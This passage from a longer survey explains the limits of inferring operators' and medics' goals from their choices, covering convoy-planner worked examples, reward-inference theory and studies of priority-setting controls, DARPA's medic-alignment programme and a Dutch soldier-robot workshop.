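Now suppose the planner considers two goals, "fast" and "hidden", with equal priors. Each day's convoy has a new destination, which it can reach by a short road or a long one. The short road is worth 2 more under "fast", the long road is worth 2 more under "hidden", and β is 1. The operator picks the short road on the first two days and the long road on the third. He actually wants speed but keeps convoys out of villages, and the short road on the third day passed through one.

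| Day | Road chosen | Probability under "fast" | Under "hidden" | Under "fast unless it passes a village" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Short | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Long | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All three | | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.683 |

With only the first two goals on its list, the planner gives "fast" a probability of 0.092 / (0.092 + 0.013), or 88 per cent. It treats the third choice as noise, which is reasonable given its assumptions, because someone who pursues "fast" with this reliability will take at least one long road in three days about 32 per cent of the time. If an engineer adds the third goal and makes the priors equal again, the probability of "fast unless it passes a village" is 87 per cent and that of "fast" falls to 12 per cent. The choices and the map are the same in both calculations. These data were adequate, but the planner's first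 list left out the goal that best explains them.

More data would strengthen the two-goal planner's wrong conclusion. Each short choice multiplies the odds of "fast" against "hidden" by e², and each long choice divides them by e². Suppose that after 30 days, with a village on every third short road, the record has 20 short choices and 10 long ones. The odds on "fast" are then e²⁰ to one, or about 485 million to one, and the planner will send the next convoy through a village.

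Estimating β from the record would make the planner less confident but would not correct it. An operator who follows "fast" two days in three has a β of about 0.35, so the planner would treat him as rather careless. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues met this problem with a robot arm. They had the arm learn less from demonstrations and physical corrections that none of the goals on its list explained well. This helped, but they write that perhaps the method's biggest limitation is that a robot whose list lacks the person's goal can still explain the input fairly well, and then treats the mismatch as slight noise.

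In the 30-day record, all ten departures from "fast" fall on village days, which noise would hardly ever produce. A program could find this pattern by checking the departures against everything marked on the map. After three days, there is only one departure, which is too few to show a pattern.

A longer list of goals has drawbacks too. If it also rained on the third day, "fast unless it rains" fits the record equally well, and the two goals with exceptions each get a probability of about 46 per cent. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reports that the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of goals. To avoid this, it describes software that proposes goals as it observes the person. For example, when someone spelling a word with blocks stacks I on N, the program adds "pink" to its list of possible words. A planner could add a goal about villages in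 the same way, but only if its map marks them.

### Choices that contradict each other

The operator's three choices only looked inconsistent. Some records really do contradict themselves, at least if the options stay the same. Suppose he takes the valley road over the ridge road on Monday, the ridge road over the forest track on Tuesday, and the forest track over the valley road on Wednesday. A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. To fit this record, it would need

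u(valley) > u(ridge) > u(forest) > u(valley)

which makes the valley's number greater than itself. No utility function can do that.

Allowing for noise makes the test less strict, since anyone can make a mistake once. An operator with no preference who tossed a coin each day would produce a cycle one time in four. With many repetitions of each choice, the test becomes exact again. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states it in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of picking one option divided by the chance of picking the other. In the convoy model, the log-odds equal β times the difference in value, and a probability of 0.88 corresponds to log-odds of about 2. Differences in value cancel when added around a cycle, so the log-odds must sum to zero. If the operator chose the first route over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each with a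 probability of 0.88, they would sum to about 6.

Xing attributes such failures to people examining some comparisons more closely than others. The better of two plans may win only slightly more than half the time because the plans are nearly equal, or because its advantage is large but hard to see. Suppose plan A is the best of three because of a detail deep in its supply annex. It beats B in 52 per cent of comparisons and C in 52 per cent, while B is obviously better than C and beats it in 70 per cent. If every pair is compared equally often, the standard fit ranks the plans by total wins and puts B first, even though A beat both B and C more often than it lost to them.

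Xing also tested votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models, and found more cycling than sampling noise could explain. Giving each model a single score therefore can't explain the votes. But the result does not show that uneven attention is the cause, because the votes come from many people, and a group can produce cycles even if each member is consistent.

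The operator's record has several possible explanations, and they call for different choices if he has to pick between the forest and the valley again on Thursday.

| Explanation | What happened | Right choice on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mind | After an ambush in the valley on Tuesday night, he came to prefer the forest | Forest |
| Two commanders | A second officer, who ranks the forest first, was on duty on Wednesday | Depends on who is on duty |
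| Unstated condition | He prefers the valley except on market days, and Wednesday was one | Valley, unless there is another market |
| Plain error | He misread the map on Wednesday | Valley |

A planner that fits one utility function to these three choices gives all the routes the same score, since each was chosen once and rejected once. It therefore treats the operator as indifferent, which is wrong in every row. To tell the explanations apart, it would need facts that a list of choices does not contain, such as who gave the order, what the operator had just heard and whether there was a market.

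An operator's actions can also change while his goal stays the same. In his first month in a district, he will change his routes as he learns the ground. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring preferences from people who are uncertain or make mistakes assume that the way these people choose stays fixed.

An engineer can always remove a cycle in an operator's choices by describing the options in more detail, for example by treating "valley on a market day" and "valley on an ordinary day" as separate options. But this works for every record, however careless the operator. If the descriptions are fine enough, he never faces the same choice twice, so he can never contradict himself, and the planner has no basis for predicting his next choice.

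### The opposite goal fits just as well

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. What a person does depends on the goal and on the process that turns the goal into decisions, with all its skills and biases. An observer sees neither. If R is the goal, p the decision process and π the resulting behaviour, then

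p(R) = π

and the observer has to work out both p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up. More observation therefore cannot help.

Their first theorem is that every goal fits. Take any R, and let p be the process that ignores its goal and always produces π. The proof is one line long, and the process it uses is absurd, but a more troublesome pair also fits. Let −R be the opposite goal, which scores every outcome the other way round, and let −p be a process that reverses whatever goal it receives and then acts as p would. The two reversals cancel:

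−p(−R) = p(R) = π

An operator who wants his convoys to arrive and is good at choosing roads behaves exactly like one who wants them destroyed and is equally bad at choosing roads that would get them destroyed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows that opposite goals can explain the same action without assuming that the player is absurdly incompetent. Alice has a full house and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. In practice, we could judge which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we bring many assumptions to such judgments.

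When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation. The program for the reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the program for the original, so the two pairs are about equally simple, and simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

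It also favours some explanations that are useless:

- The person has no goal and simply does π.
- The person's only goal is to do whatever π prescribes, and they succeed every time.
- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what π prescribes, and they fail every time.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much shorter than a description of π itself. Each of these three pairs adds only a line or two to that description, so they are among the shortest possible.

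A sensible account of a person is probably longer, but this is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include such facts and separate them from what people really value, which cultures and individuals disagree about. The proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Program length depends on the language, and someone could invent one in which the sensible account takes a single character.

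For military software, the reversed pair is the least serious problem. An engineer can simply assume that the operator is not trying to lose his own convoys, which is almost always true, although nobody can derive it from the record. But this assumption does not help with harder questions, such as whether he took the long road to avoid a village or because he misread the map.

### Assuming or learning how people err

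People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that software needs some too. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough to work out the rest from data.

Software that infers people's goals from their actions can allow for known human weaknesses, but assuming the wrong weakness can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who underestimates the work a paper needs. The student starts a month early, expects to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Software that instead assumes a weakness for immediate pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft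 so that the student can write it again.

A person's errors can be informative if the observer makes the right assumption about them. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie close to a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer cannot tell which it is. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can identify it.

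Other researchers model the limits of people's planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes software that models people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and then planning again. It was better than the older methods at inferring goals from attempts that failed or doubled back. It could therefore recognize that a driver who turns round at a dead end is still trying to reach the depot.

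Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by having a neural network learn the decision process from data. The data came from simulated demonstrators in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half also acted with some randomness. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the goals the software had inferred.

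| How the software modelled the demonstrator | Share of possible reward, average over all demonstrators | Correct predictions of an optimal demonstrator's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learned first from tasks with known goals | 90% | 62% |
| Learned together with the goals, starting from a rational model | 86% | 64% |
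| Learned together with the goals, with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The version with the fewest assumptions predicted behaviour best, so a developer who tested only predictions would have chosen it, even though it recovered almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about the versions that worked. When they replaced the neural network with an exact planning calculation, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation scored highest for all six demonstrators without noise, but it averaged only 72 per cent overall because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones, and real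 operators are noisy.

Learning from tasks with known goals also suits armies unusually well, because a training exercise has a written mission. However, the method works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in the exercise as in the field. Shah and colleagues find this assumption reasonable for variations of the same task, but think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

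### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of an operator will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goal. Two groups of researchers have reached different answers.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with the bad case. They prove that a tiny difference between the assumed and the real behaviour can produce an enormous error in the inferred goal. But the real behaviour has to differ at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, as if an adversary had arranged it. Under a smoothness condition, they prove that the expected squared error in the goal is at most

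(2 / c) × (the gap between assumed and real behaviour)

where c is larger the more sharply the data distinguish between goals. If operators with different goals mostly behave alike, c is small and the guarantee is weak.

The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The software had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the software's model from near-perfect flying towards an imitation of the ten players, the error in its estimate of the pad's position fell steadily. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which way to shift the model because they already had data on the players' behaviour. A designer without such data may correct for the wrong weakness and make the model less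 like the real operator.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They find that the noisily rational model tolerates some kinds of error, but neither it nor the other standard models tolerates even a slight mistake about what the person's actions lead to or about the discount factor, which sets how much a later gain or loss counts compared with one now. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two goals, an arbitrarily small mistake about either can produce an error of about 0.5 in the inferred goal.

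The discount factor can do this because large gains and losses may nearly cancel. Suppose a goal gives 98 points for reaching a hill and takes away 100 for leaving it one step later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.98 is indifferent to the detour, since 98 − 0.98 × 100 = 0, but someone with a factor of 0.99 loses a point by taking it. If both amounts are a thousand times larger, the first person is still indifferent, while the second loses a thousand points. Software that wrongly assumes a factor of 0.98 cannot distinguish these two goals from the person's behaviour, although the difference matters a great deal to that person.

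The two groups measure error differently, and Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single goal fits the data best. Skalse and Abate also consider every possible goal, while the software in the lander experiment had to find only one number, the position of the pad. Few operators have goals like the one about the hill, and a short list of plausible goals would exclude it, but a short list also excluded the village. So a designer must balance the risk of leaving out the true goal against the risk of admitting strange ones that fit equally well.

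Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly makes these limits more precise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes which goals produce identical noisy choices. In the convoy example, adding 5 points to both roads leaves the probability at 0.88. The ambiguity is harmless while the planner only chooses between roads, but it matters if the planner has to decide whether to send a convoy at all. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model with the wrong discount factor can fit behaviour perfectly, yet infer the wrong rewards and mispredict what people would do if conditions changed. Some predictions about changed conditions remain correct despite such errors, so a designer can check which predictions the planner depends on.

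Collecting more data solves only part of the problem. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) divides the error in an inferred reward into three terms. The first is statistical and shrinks with the square root of the number of human comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The second depends on how wrong the software's model of the situation is, and the third comes from a technical adjustment in the fitting. Varying the data can help more than adding to it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that even infinite data cannot in general recover the complete rewards, and suggests observing people in different environments. For the convoys, that would mean running exercises on several maps, some with a village on the short road and some without.

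### Machines that can ask

The planner has so far only recorded what the operator did. In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to papers by Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). The machine scores well only by doing what the person wants, so it benefits from learning the goal, either by asking or by waiting for a correction.

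After the operator's three choices, the planner with two goals gives "hidden" a 12 per cent chance. Taking the short road loses 2 points if it is the wrong choice, so the expected loss is about 0.24 points, and the planner should ask whenever the penalty for asking is smaller. But uncertainty leads a machine to ask a useful question only if the machine is uncertain about the right thing. If the planner asks "fast or hidden?", the operator will probably answer "fast", and the planner's confidence in the route through the village will rise. After 30 days, the planner will not ask at all, because at odds of 485 million to one its expected loss is about four billionths of a point, less than any realistic penalty for interrupting the operator.

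Scale has been another obstacle. *AssistanceZero* reports that earlier studies used around ten or fewer possible goals, in small grid worlds with tasks such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. That is a large technical advance, but even a list that long can omit the goal a person actually has, as the drone planner's formula did despite its infinitely many settings.

The operator can also help by choosing actions that reveal his goal. If two roads are equally short and only one passes a village, taking the other adds no distance and shows the planner what he cares about, provided the right goal is on the planner's list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that in one class of assistance games, a person who acts this way can reveal his goal in a single step to a machine designed to interpret such actions. A machine that infers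 the goal from ordinary task behaviour reaches a ceiling in the same games. They tested the method on a simple block-building task. In the field, the operator would need to know that the planner was learning from him, and a planner designed to look for signals may mistake a choice he made without thinking for one.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that a machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function the person has but assumes there is one. This assumption is false for the two commanders who share a convoy route. The machine may settle on a compromise that neither would accept, when it should find out who is on duty.

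Orders raise the same problem as actions, because what an operator leaves out depends on what he believes. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study people who don't mention a step because they think it is unavoidable. For example, a tourist wants to see the river and the city centre on his way to an art museum, but he only asks for a route to the museum because he thinks every route passes through both. The software sends him by metro, which he didn't know the city had, and he sees neither.

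The method starts with a set of maps the person might have in mind. For each map, the software finds the places that every route to the goal must pass through, because the person would not bother to mention those. If its own route can include all of these places, it asks nothing. Otherwise, it asks about one place at a time, in an order that minimizes the expected burden of questions, until it finds a route that is sure to satisfy the person or establishes that none exists. The person only has to recognize a wish when the software names it, which is easier than listing every wish beforehand.

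A commander who orders supplies to a depot may expect the convoy to pass a checkpoint because he knows of only one bridge. If the planner has data on a ford, this method would lead it to include the checkpoint or ask about it. The planner would not ask about the village, which the commander wants the convoy to avoid, because the method identifies only places he expects the convoy to visit.

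## Systems that ask for priorities instead of guessing them

An operator who sets the priorities in planning software doesn't have to wait for it to infer them from his choices. He also gives it information about those priorities that, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, his choices alone can't provide. But he can set only the priorities that the controls allow, and he has to know what each setting will do.

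### Four vehicles and five priorities

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested such controls in a simulation with four uncrewed vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a helicopter, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles searched an area of land and water for ten hidden targets, followed the hostile ones and, when orders allowed, destroyed them. One operator supervised all four vehicles, identified each target and approved every weapon launch, but could not give orders to individual vehicles.

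The vehicles divided the work by auction. Each one carried planning software that bid on tasks, and the bid was how much the task would raise the score of that vehicle's plan. If following a tank would add 0.5 to the helicopter's score and 0.3 to the fixed-wing aircraft's, the helicopter would bid more and get the task. Whenever the software found an overall plan at least 5 per cent better than the current one, a button flashed, and the operator could accept the new plan, reject it or try to drag another task into it.

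In the adjustable versions, the scores came from an objective function with five quantities: area covered, search tasks the operator had requested, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed, and fuel efficiency. Quantities the operator selected had a weight of 1, and the others had a weight of 0.05. If the operator did not select destroying hostile targets, its weight was zero so that the software would not plan an attack without permission.

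With these weights, selecting a quantity strongly affected which plan won. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and the operator selects only area coverage, a plan that tracks every target loses to a plan that tracks none but covers 6 percentage points more area. Selecting area coverage also made the vehicles ignore the operator's own search requests. An operator who thought he was asking for a little more searching would not have expected these effects.

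The thirty participants were students and researchers with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. Ten used a planner with a fixed objective function, ten could select one quantity at a time, and ten could select any combination. Each person flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The changing orders started with "cover as much area as possible" and a ban on destroying anything, and ended with an order to destroy all hostile targets.

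| Result | Fixed priorities | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered, targets found and tracked, hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Targets found in the first five minutes of the changing mission | Fewer | Most | Fewer |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled after new intelligence | Fewest | More | More |
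| Average changes to the priorities | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who destroyed a target when orders forbade it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Operators' ratings of their own performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

### More confident, with the same results

The operators who could combine priorities thought they had done better than the others did, but their overall results were no better. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The fixed planner was also hard to beat, because it already ranked tasks by priority and its operators could still steer the vehicles by requesting searches.

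Clare and colleagues had also chosen the five quantities to match the measures they told operators would be used to judge their performance. Nobody in the experiment needed to express a goal that the designers had left out, such as keeping a village from noticing the search. The results therefore show how people use a complete set of controls, which operators in the field may not have.

Higher confidence with the same results could be harmful if it leads an operator to check plans less carefully. But operators who could change the priorities were better at relabelling unknown targets, and those with the combined controls answered some messages faster during the changing mission. They also did better on questions about the mission, although one of the two comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance and the paper is inconsistent about which. The controls did not make operators measurably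 busier. An operator with other duties might well prefer such a system even if it destroyed no more targets.

The most likely explanation is that choosing priorities kept people thinking about the mission's goals. All three groups found more targets when the orders changed every five minutes, but Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the new orders guided the operators or just reminded them what they were trying to do. If reminders explain the effect, a periodic message would be a simpler way to get part of it. Better plans are less likely to explain the effect, because satisfaction with the plans did not differ between the groups. One participant who could combine all five priorities wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

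Operators who selected one priority at a time did well when their orders had a single aim. They found the most targets in the first five minutes, when the priority was searching. But three of the ten destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the three mistakes had fallen randomly among the thirty participants, the chance of all three being in that group would have been about 3 per cent. The system's rules mean that each of the three must have selected destroying hostile targets as the priority and then approved a launch.

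Clare and colleagues suspect that frequent switching caused the mistakes. An operator with two priorities had to keep switching between them, and each switch changed what the software would do next. The priority setting had in effect become a mode, and as with other modes, operators could forget which one was active.

Even with the combined controls, operators could not express all the orders. Ten minutes into the changing mission, the orders ranked tracking first, fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. An operator could select all three, which gave them equal priority, or tracking alone, which made fuel almost worthless and ruled out attacks. Clare and colleagues had allowed only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. They suggest rankings or high, medium and low settings for later work.

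An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, summarized by Clare and colleagues, shows how a score can leave out things operators care about. Six participants planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft, with instructions to maximize target value and minimize time. The plans scored best on those two measures in the version that didn't let participants change the objective function. But participants rated the version with the most control highest, and said afterwards that they had also considered other things, including how much risk to accept.

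Whether the participants planned badly depends on what their commander would have wanted. If he cared only about value and time, they had replaced his priorities with their own, and the fixed planner served him better. If he also minded losing aircraft, the instructions were incomplete and the lower-scoring plans may have been better. Letting an operator set the weights makes the software follow his priorities, but those may still differ from his commander's as much as before.

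### Calling a play

Numbers may be the wrong way to express priorities. Clare and colleagues cite a study by Hanson and colleagues in which operators planning drone routes thought more about overall goals and tactical objectives than about numerical optimization. Playbook, a system by Miller and colleagues, lets operators work at the level of goals and objectives. It groups common tasks of uncrewed vehicles into "plays", as a sports team does, and the operator picks one from a set of templates.

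People agree on what a play means before they need to use it. For example, the drone's operator and its engineers might agree that a play called "watch road" includes an orbit, a list of things that trigger an alert, a reporting schedule and a rule against landing on the road. The operator learns this in training and can later use two words instead of a page of settings. Soldiers use doctrinal terms in the same way, although Shattuck's officers sometimes disagreed about them. The software's definition of a play stays the same until someone changes it, but the operator can still misremember it.

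The play can also specify which decisions the software may make alone. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes a 2003 proposal by Miller and Parasuraman to divide tasks into simple sub-tasks, each with its own level of automation. In "watch road", the software could adjust the orbit by itself but would need approval to follow a truck. This avoids the problem of Patriot's automatic mode, which handed almost the whole engagement over to the software at once.

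Clare and colleagues report that Playbook worked in an experimental setting, but they doubt it would be flexible enough for complex and uncertain missions because it limits operators to predefined plays. That criticism also applies to their own planner, whose five on-off settings allow only 32 combinations.

Plays are difficult to use when one almost fits the order. Suppose the operator wants the drone to watch the road without alarming the village. The "watch road" play provides the right alerts but has the drone orbit low over the houses. Another play, "covert search", keeps the drone at a distance but sends no live pictures. If the operator calls "watch road", a backbrief that only repeats the play's name will not reveal the low orbit.

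Dividing plays into sub-tasks helps here because the operator could keep "watch road" and change only the orbit, if he had time and a setting for distance from houses. Planning software that accepts written intent lets him describe an exception more freely, but he still has to think of the village before the drone takes off.

### Matching an algorithm to a medic

Systems that use weights or plays depend on someone knowing what the priorities should be. In a mass-casualty event, experienced medics may disagree about whether to treat several moderately wounded soldiers, to save the most lives, or to use scarce supplies on the most badly wounded one. DARPA (2025) told companies that wanted to join its In the Moment programme that it was interested in difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not in AI trained for tasks with a clear right answer.

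The programme therefore measures how a particular person decides and sets an algorithm to decide in a similar way. It began in 2022, and DARPA (2022) planned for it to last three and a half years. DARPA (2023) chose Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure people's attributes, Kitware and Parallax to build the algorithms, and CACI to run the evaluation, so the companies building the algorithms do not grade them.

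Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* how decision attributes are measured. These are stable traits that affect how someone chooses when no option is clearly right, such as the weight a medic gives to the number of lives saved or to how well survivors will be able to function. Participants fill in psychological questionnaires and then decide a series of hypothetical cases. The software still infers priorities from choices, as the convoy planner did, but researchers wrote these cases to bring out one attribute at a time.

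The result is a profile for each attribute, which records how strongly the person tends to express it and how much this varies between cases. To compare a person's profile P with an algorithm's profile Q, Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D measures how poorly M approximates each of them. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles that do not overlap. Suppose a medic treats a victim before an equally injured attacker in 80 per cent of cases. An algorithm that does so in 70 per cent of cases diverges from her profile by about 0.01, and one that does so in 20 per cent diverges by about 0.28.

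A low divergence does not guarantee agreement in any given case. For example, in ten cases, the medic might treat the attacker first only in the two where he is a teenager, while the algorithm does so in two other cases. The divergence is zero because it compares only how often each favours the victim, and both do so 80 per cent of the time. It therefore does not reflect the medic's condition about age, and the two disagree in four of the ten cases.

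Cohn and colleagues expect some variation in a person's choices and attribute it to the same value applied in different circumstances. A medic who wants to save as many lives as possible may start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the critical ones once enough lives are safe. This is a reasonable account of a person, but an algorithm that has to copy her decisions must be given the number of lives she considers enough.

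Preliminary analyses suggested that measuring a profile accurately also takes 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. Cohn and colleagues used fewer and smoothed the answers with kernel density estimation, which spreads each answer into a small bump and adds the bumps together. Smoothing gives a usable curve but no new information about the medic. With ten questions, the standard error on a true tendency of 80 per cent is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 with forty questions.

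Developers can use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to produce a matching algorithm. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software in which the user chooses an attribute and a target, such as a high setting for "moral desert", and the program loads instructions for that target into the model. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides test cases in which each answer is labeled as high or low on an attribute, so developers can check whether the model picks the answer that fits the setting.

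### Do medics delegate to the match?

The programme's evaluation team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results for 64. The team measured four attributes: how much a medic considers a patient's moral responsibility for the situation, favours patients from their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones.

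Each participant then saw decisions by several AI decision-makers, including a close match, a poor match and a baseline with no adjustment. When forced to choose between the close match and the baseline, participants delegated to the match 85 per cent of the time. They also trusted an AI more the closer its decisions were to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which explained roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

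The two results are compatible, because a small preference can repeatedly decide a forced choice. The 85 per cent figure shows which of two algorithms medics preferred, but they could not choose to keep the decision themselves, so it does not show how often they would delegate in the field. McVay and colleagues also report that the measured attributes predicted behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which participants treated patients. This is some evidence that people's answers to written questions reflect how they act.

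A pilot study raises doubt about what the trust means. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage cases to 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating rose by a factor of 1.87. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of giving a rating above a certain level to 65 per cent. Agreement made participants trust the AI more even though they lacked the expertise to recognize a good decision.

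Explanations did little to win over people who disagreed with the AI. They had the greatest effect on people who already agreed, and the overall drop in trust when the AI gave no explanation was not statistically significant. A medic who objects to a decision may therefore keep objecting after reading the reasons, and a commander would sometimes want that.

People's trust in an algorithm that resembles them is a poor guide to whether it should have authority. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that sensible delegation depends on an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions available to it. An AI with exactly the same priorities as a medic can still kill a patient if it misjudges the bleeding. Matching a medic perfectly may also copy a trait the army would rather discourage, such as favouring one's own unit.

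The newest trial took place in Britain in October 2025, at Colchester and Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 news story from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, researchers first measured participants' attributes at a desk and then used virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose attributes did or did not match theirs, and decided whether they would delegate to it. The researchers told them only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl gave no results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was continuing.

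Hiding the AI separates the effect of similar priorities from people's feelings about machines, but medics in the field would know what they were delegating to. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions and another in which they were more willing to delegate to a machine, so knowing could make medics more or less willing to delegate.

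DARPA has extended the programme to cybersecurity. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says that the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to delegate decisions without human supervision. A medic who reviews each choice can catch the case of the teenage attacker, but without review the decision depends on whether the profile captured what matters.

That depends in turn on which attributes the researchers asked about, and their lists differ. The test cases from 2024 covered six, including fairness and following protocol. The American evaluation measured four. Dstl's published list replaces two of those four, personal safety and the search for more casualties, with quality and quantity of life. None of these lists has an attribute that would cover, for example, a medic who always tries to keep a wounded child with a parent.

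### Eight soldiers and a robotic dog

With checkboxes, plays and triage questions, people can state only the priorities that someone asks about or that they have already thought of. Walking through a mission in detail can bring out more of them. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which researchers at the Dutch institute TNO tried this with soldiers and a dog-shaped robot.

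Their scenario begins with an explosion in a block of flats, which may be an accident or an attack. One team has to rescue victims and another has to gather intelligence covertly on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five unarmed robots with cameras, microphones and heat sensors. The researchers assumed the robots had abilities that might exist in about eight years. They included situations in which a robot searches a house partly on its own, works out of sight or loses its connection.

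Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality while walking on a treadmill. A week later, in a workshop, they went through the scenario step by step and discussed what mattered to them.

Several of their expectations concerned things that a settings screen for a house search might easily omit. The robot's camera is about 70 centimetres above the floor, so it could miss a victim or object that a standing person would see from 180 centimetres. The robot cannot arrest someone in the house if the team needs to. An enemy who spots the robot will expect soldiers to follow. The researchers considered requiring people to stay close to the robot, which would limit how far it could search alone.

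The soldiers also pointed out that a robot on a covert mission has to move silently. The researchers doubted that this would be possible within eight years and proposed keeping robots out of missions that require silence. That rule would probably exclude the robots from the intelligence team, which makes up half of the scenario the researchers wrote.

Some of the soldiers' expectations conflicted. They did not want to have to approve many of the robot's actions, but they felt less in control when they did not know what it was doing out of sight. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making more of the difficult decisions beforehand, for example by forbidding a drone to fly low over civilians. The soldiers replied that missions seldom go as planned, so the robot would also need instructions for what to do if things changed. To write those instructions, people would again have to anticipate what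 could happen.

The study had no comparison group that only listed its priorities, so it cannot show how much the virtual mission added to an ordinary discussion. The scenario also directed attention to the problems built into it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend including representatives of civilians in such exercises, but the participants in this one were soldiers. The soldiers named residents' privacy as a value, but nobody who might live in such a house was there to explain what a robot search would mean to them.

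## Machine-made battle plans in the 2025 Air Force trials

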